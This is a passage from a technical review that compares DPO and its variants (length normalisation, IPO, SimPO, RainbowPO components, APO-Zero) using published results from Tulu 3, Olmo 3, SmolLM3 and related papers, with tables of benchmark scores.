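Ahrabian and colleagues searched the same learning rates for DPO with and without length normalisation on Phi-3 Medium. At their best settings, the two were almost tied in direct comparison, with the length-normalised model winning 49.5% of prompts and standard DPO 49.0%. But the length-normalised model's answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, and its KL divergence from the SFT model was 26% lower. Shorter answers explain only part of that reduction, since KL per token was also about 12% lower. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's and its KL was 21% lower, so its KL per token was slightly higher.

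The choice that most influenced open models came from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of assistants that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama 3.1. Ai2 compared four algorithms by training an early SFT version on UltraFeedback with each one and averaging the results over a range of benchmarks.

| Algorithm | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | – | 55.7 |
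| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 55.5 |
| PPO | 0.0325 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 54.5 |
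| SimPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 51.8 |

Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT model, so the developers adopted it. But they tried six settings of it and only one of DPO. At DPO's learning rate and number of epochs, length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 55.7, and only one of its four runs beat DPO. The winning run used one epoch instead of three, which raised the score by 3.9 points at the same β. The developers did not try DPO with one epoch, so the table is at least as good evidence for shorter training as for length normalisation.

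Such a choice could easily have been different, because in later tests on the 70-billion-parameter model the better learning rate depended on the mixture of preference data. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ beat 2 × 10⁻⁷ by 1.6 points on one mixture but lost by 3.2 points on another.

The developers also compared DPO with PPO more closely and found that PPO scored slightly lower on average. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much computing time. They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and said PPO might improve with more work. They kept DPO for training on preferences and used PPO mainly for tasks with checkable answers.

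Other researchers have since copied the recipe. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used length-normalised DPO to compare datasets on eight open SFT models, with β = 5 for seven of them, and cited the Tulu 3 recommendation. It also wrongly calls the standard DPO loss inherently length-normalised. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026) used the length-normalised loss with β = 5 for OLMo 2, another Ai2 model. The recipe is therefore usable on several models, but neither paper made a new comparison with tuned DPO before adopting it.

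### The link function and the target margin

Replacing DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss lowered GPT-4's length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points and its raw win rate by 3.2. Zhao and colleagues tuned both losses and chose β = 0.001 for IPO, which sets the target margin at 500. With the target that far away, the squared loss is almost a straight line over most of training. At a margin of 100, its slope is still 80% of its initial value, compared with 54% for DPO at β = 0.01. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about IPO's stopping point.

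In the earlier comparisons, IPO did better than DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B test and in Li's test, but worse in Meng and colleagues'. Developers therefore have no general reason to expect a gain from IPO's square loss.

The best target margin that Zhao and colleagues found for DPO was 0.001, which changes the first update by only 0.05%. That run also used half of plain DPO's β, so its 0.7-point deficit reflects the lower β and chance more than the margin. A second series of runs is more informative, because it kept β at its best value while raising the margin towards 0.5, and win rates fell steadily.

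This makes sense for a loss with a reference policy. A margin delays the point at which the gradient from a pair begins to shrink, and lowering β does much the same, so a margin adds little once β is well chosen. SimPO is different because its pairs start from the SFT model's own ranking, and Meng and colleagues found that a moderate margin improved its output.

### Dropping or mixing the reference policy

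SimPO and RainbowPO without contextual scaling can be compared unusually cleanly because their only listed difference is the mixing weight, which was 0 for SimPO (no SFT reference) and 0.25 for the RainbowPO variant. Both used β = 10, a margin parameter of 0.1, and the same learning rate and warm-up. Whether the mixed reference helped depends on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-controlled win rates were 48.40% for SimPO and 48.52% for the RainbowPO variant. With the Llama judge, the variant led by 2.5 points after length correction and 3.5 before it.

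Mixing looked more useful when Zhao and colleagues compared it with a full reference policy, adding 1.6 points on average to length-normalised DPO. But when they removed it from the finished RainbowPO, two scores fell slightly, two rose slightly, and the average didn't change. If mixing and contextual scaling both mainly adjust how strongly each pair affects training, one may make the other unnecessary.

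Dropping the reference policy is riskier. In *Tulu 3*, two SimPO runs on UltraFeedback's existing responses scored 2.8 and 3.9 points below the SFT model. SimPO did much better in the RainbowPO experiments, where the model had written the responses itself. This fits earlier findings that losses without a reference policy are unstable on responses from other models. But off-policy data does not always harm SimPO more than DPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training OLMo-7B-SFT lowered its average over seven knowledge and reasoning tests by 0.7 points with SimPO and 1.6 with DPO.

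Saving memory used to be another reason to drop the reference policy. Tulu 3 avoided most of the extra memory use by computing the reference log-probabilities once before training and storing them, instead of keeping a second model in memory. Training losses were nearly identical with the two methods.

### Weighting examples by prompt

Contextual scaling accounts for 3.14 of the 3.26 points in RainbowPO's headline lead over SimPO, and mixing accounts for the other 0.12. With Llama as the judge, contextual scaling helped much less, raising the length-controlled score by 0.6 points and lowering the raw score by 0.3. Adding it to plain DPO lowered both the length-controlled and raw scores when GPT-4 was the judge.

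The method takes the reference model's average uncertainty about the next token, as a share of the maximum possible, and multiplies the margin by the negative logarithm of that share. The factor is 2.3 for a prompt with 10% of the maximum uncertainty and 1.2 for one with 30%. Most factors may therefore be above 1, in which case the method raises the average β as well as varying it between prompts. Zhao and colleagues left β at 10 when they added the scaling. A run without scaling, but with β multiplied by the average factor, would show whether the variation between prompts matters.

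Related methods have a mixed record, since β-DPO did worse than DPO in Li's experiment and ε-DPO did better in its inventors' own.

### An added SFT loss

Adding an SFT loss with a weight of 0.1 to length-normalised DPO lowered the length-controlled win rate judged by GPT-4 by 4.4 points, the largest drop from any component. How strongly that loss affects training depends on whether it is summed or averaged over tokens. The paper's formula adds the total log-probability of the chosen response, while the preference term divides by length. For a 400-token response at the start of training, the preference term gives that log-probability a weight of $\frac{10}{400} \times 0.5 = 0.0125$, and the SFT term gives it a weight of 0.1, eight times as much. If the code averaged over tokens instead, as SFT code usually does, the SFT term would be 50 times weaker than the preference term.

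*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* also reports that DPO with an SFT loss scored below plain DPO in eight of nine comparisons, across three models and three preference datasets. On OLMo-7B-SFT, the average score on the seven knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 4.9 points, and the score on one of them, a set of science questions, fell by 12.8. Training a model to imitate the chosen responses doesn't necessarily preserve its knowledge, because those responses may be unlike the text it learned from.

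The evidence for adding an SFT loss comes from other tasks. Meng and colleagues found that it raised SimPO's GSM8K accuracy by 8 points, and Razin and colleagues found that it kept refusals from collapsing. The TRL library's documentation, as reproduced in Mintlify's *dpo trainer*, also includes it in a ready-made combination of losses, with a weight of 1.0 compared with 0.8 for the DPO loss. An SFT loss is most justified when only a few answers are acceptable, as in mathematics or safety training, and least justified when the aim is a higher win rate in conversation.

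### Rejection sampling and the contrast within a pair

Rejection sampling changes which responses enter the dataset. Zhao and colleagues tested a version that ranks many responses to a prompt by reward and accepts each one with probability $e^{(P-1)/\tau}$, where $P$ is its percentile on a scale from 0 to 1. The best and worst accepted responses form the pair. At their chosen τ = 0.2, a top response is always accepted and a median one only 8% of the time, so the rejected response in a pair is often fairly good.

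This made almost no difference to plain DPO and lowered the average of length-normalised DPO by 0.9 points. The best τ was the smallest tested, so the search may have missed a better value. Moving both responses towards the optimal policy's output, as the method intends, also narrows the gap between them.

Developers of some recent open models have gone the opposite way and widened the gap. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes reasoning models that Ai2 trained with SFT, then DPO on deliberately high-contrast pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The idea behind such pairs comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is especially good. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

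| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

DPO produced most of the total gain in mathematics and programming here, though it slightly worsened the model's ability to follow precise instructions. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. So the developers' stated reasons for the DPO stage concern the data and the stage that follows. These results don't compare DPO with its variants.

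High contrast between chosen and rejected responses doesn't guarantee a large gain from DPO. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on pairs in which a larger model generated the chosen response and a smaller one from the same family generated the rejected one. Five such datasets raised the average over seven benchmarks by 0.55 points, while the varied preference mixture made for OLMo 2 raised it by 3.18. When Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the gain was only 0.17.

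### Hugging Face's choice for SmolLM3

Hugging Face chose a pointwise loss, APO-Zero, for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained on 11 trillion tokens (*SmolLM3*, 2025). Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the team made this choice. The model can answer directly or reason at length first, so the developers needed preference data for both modes. For direct answers, they used a Tulu 3 instruction-following dataset. For reasoning, they used responses from Qwen3-32B as the chosen examples and responses from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones.

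The developers then trained for one epoch with each of several losses. APO-Zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 points over the SFT model and had the best overall results on other kinds of task. The IFEval gain is measured from the SFT model, so it doesn't show how far APO-Zero was ahead of DPO. The developers describe switching losses as a one-line change in TRL, and the only searches over learning rate and β that they report came after they had chosen APO-Zero.

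The choice is still compatible with Gorbatovski and colleagues' results. They found that pointwise losses did clearly worse at 8B but not at 3B, and their main benchmarks used a judge to score answers, whereas IFEval uses a program.

In the later searches, the best learning rates were roughly a tenth of the SFT rate, and the developers settled on 10⁻⁶. Results were fairly stable between 2,000 and 340,000 preference pairs, though long reasoning declined somewhat beyond 100,000. Among β values from 0.01 to 0.99, 0.1 worked best, and lower values left the model worse than before preference training. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a β of 0.003 worked best for the same loss on Llama 3.1 8B.

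The β result suggests that SmolLM3 benefited from staying closer to its starting point. In APO-Zero, as in DPO, a higher β usually keeps the model nearer the reference policy, because the gradient on a response shrinks after a smaller change in its probability. Hugging Face instead interprets the result as a reason to follow the preference data more closely, on the grounds that a low β keeps the model near the reference policy.

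The developers skipped reinforcement learning for the release, mainly because they lacked time. When they returned to it, GRPO nearly doubled accuracy on AIME 2025 in the direct-answer mode compared with offline methods such as APO. Interest in the field has also moved toward reinforcement learning. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* compares the excitement about new DPO methods in 2024 to the excitement about reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026.

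### A specialised task

In personalised writing, the choice of pairs can matter more than the choice of loss. In the preliminary tests in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, DPO and KTO nearly tied on ROUGE-1, another measure of overlap. DPO scored 0.355 and KTO 0.352 on film and television reviews, and they scored 0.371 and 0.364 on music reviews. KTO was very slightly ahead on ROUGE-L. IPO scored only 0.161 on the music reviews. That gap is so large that unsuitable settings are a more likely cause than the shape of IPO's loss curve.

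In the main experiments, the researchers kept the DPO loss and changed how they selected pairs. On product reviews, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.327 to 0.499. Their selection rule ranked candidates by ROUGE, so scoring with ROUGE favoured it. Even so, no change to the loss in the preliminary comparison improved on DPO by nearly as much.

### The evidence for each component

The table lists the results for each component, including those from earlier comparisons. Point changes for RainbowPO are averages over its four win rates unless the table names a measure.

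| Component | Evidence for | Evidence against | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | Largest effect in the RainbowPO ablation (4.9 points); best score in the Tulu 3 test; shorter answers and lower KL on Phi-3 | No gain in GPT-4's raw win rate; DPO had a lower learning rate in one test and fewer tries in another | Needs its own β, usually between 1 and 10; most useful when DPO makes answers too long |
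| Square link function | IPO ahead of DPO on Li's mathematics problems | 1.7 points worse than DPO on Llama 3 8B; behind DPO in Meng and colleagues' tests | No general reason to prefer it; β must suit the implementation |
| Target margin | Moderate values improved SimPO | Win rates fell as the margin grew in DPO | Worth tuning only without a reference policy |
| No reference policy | SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in two laboratories | SimPO fell below the SFT model in the Tulu 3 test | Safer with responses from the model itself; little memory saved if reference values are stored |
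| Mixed reference policy | Added 1.6 points to length-normalised DPO | Removing it from RainbowPO cost nothing on average | Tested on one model and one benchmark |
| Weighting by prompt | Added 3.1 points to GPT-4's LC win rate in RainbowPO | Little effect on plain DPO or with the Llama judge; may also raise the average β | Needs a comparison with a retuned constant β |
| Added SFT loss | Better mathematics with SimPO; prevented a collapse in refusals | Cost 2.3 points in conversation; lower knowledge scores on OLMo-7B-SFT | For tasks with few acceptable answers; check whether the code sums or averages over tokens |
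| Rejection sampling | Added 0.1 points to DPO, within noise | Cost 0.9 points with length normalisation | No clear benefit over pairing the best and worst responses |
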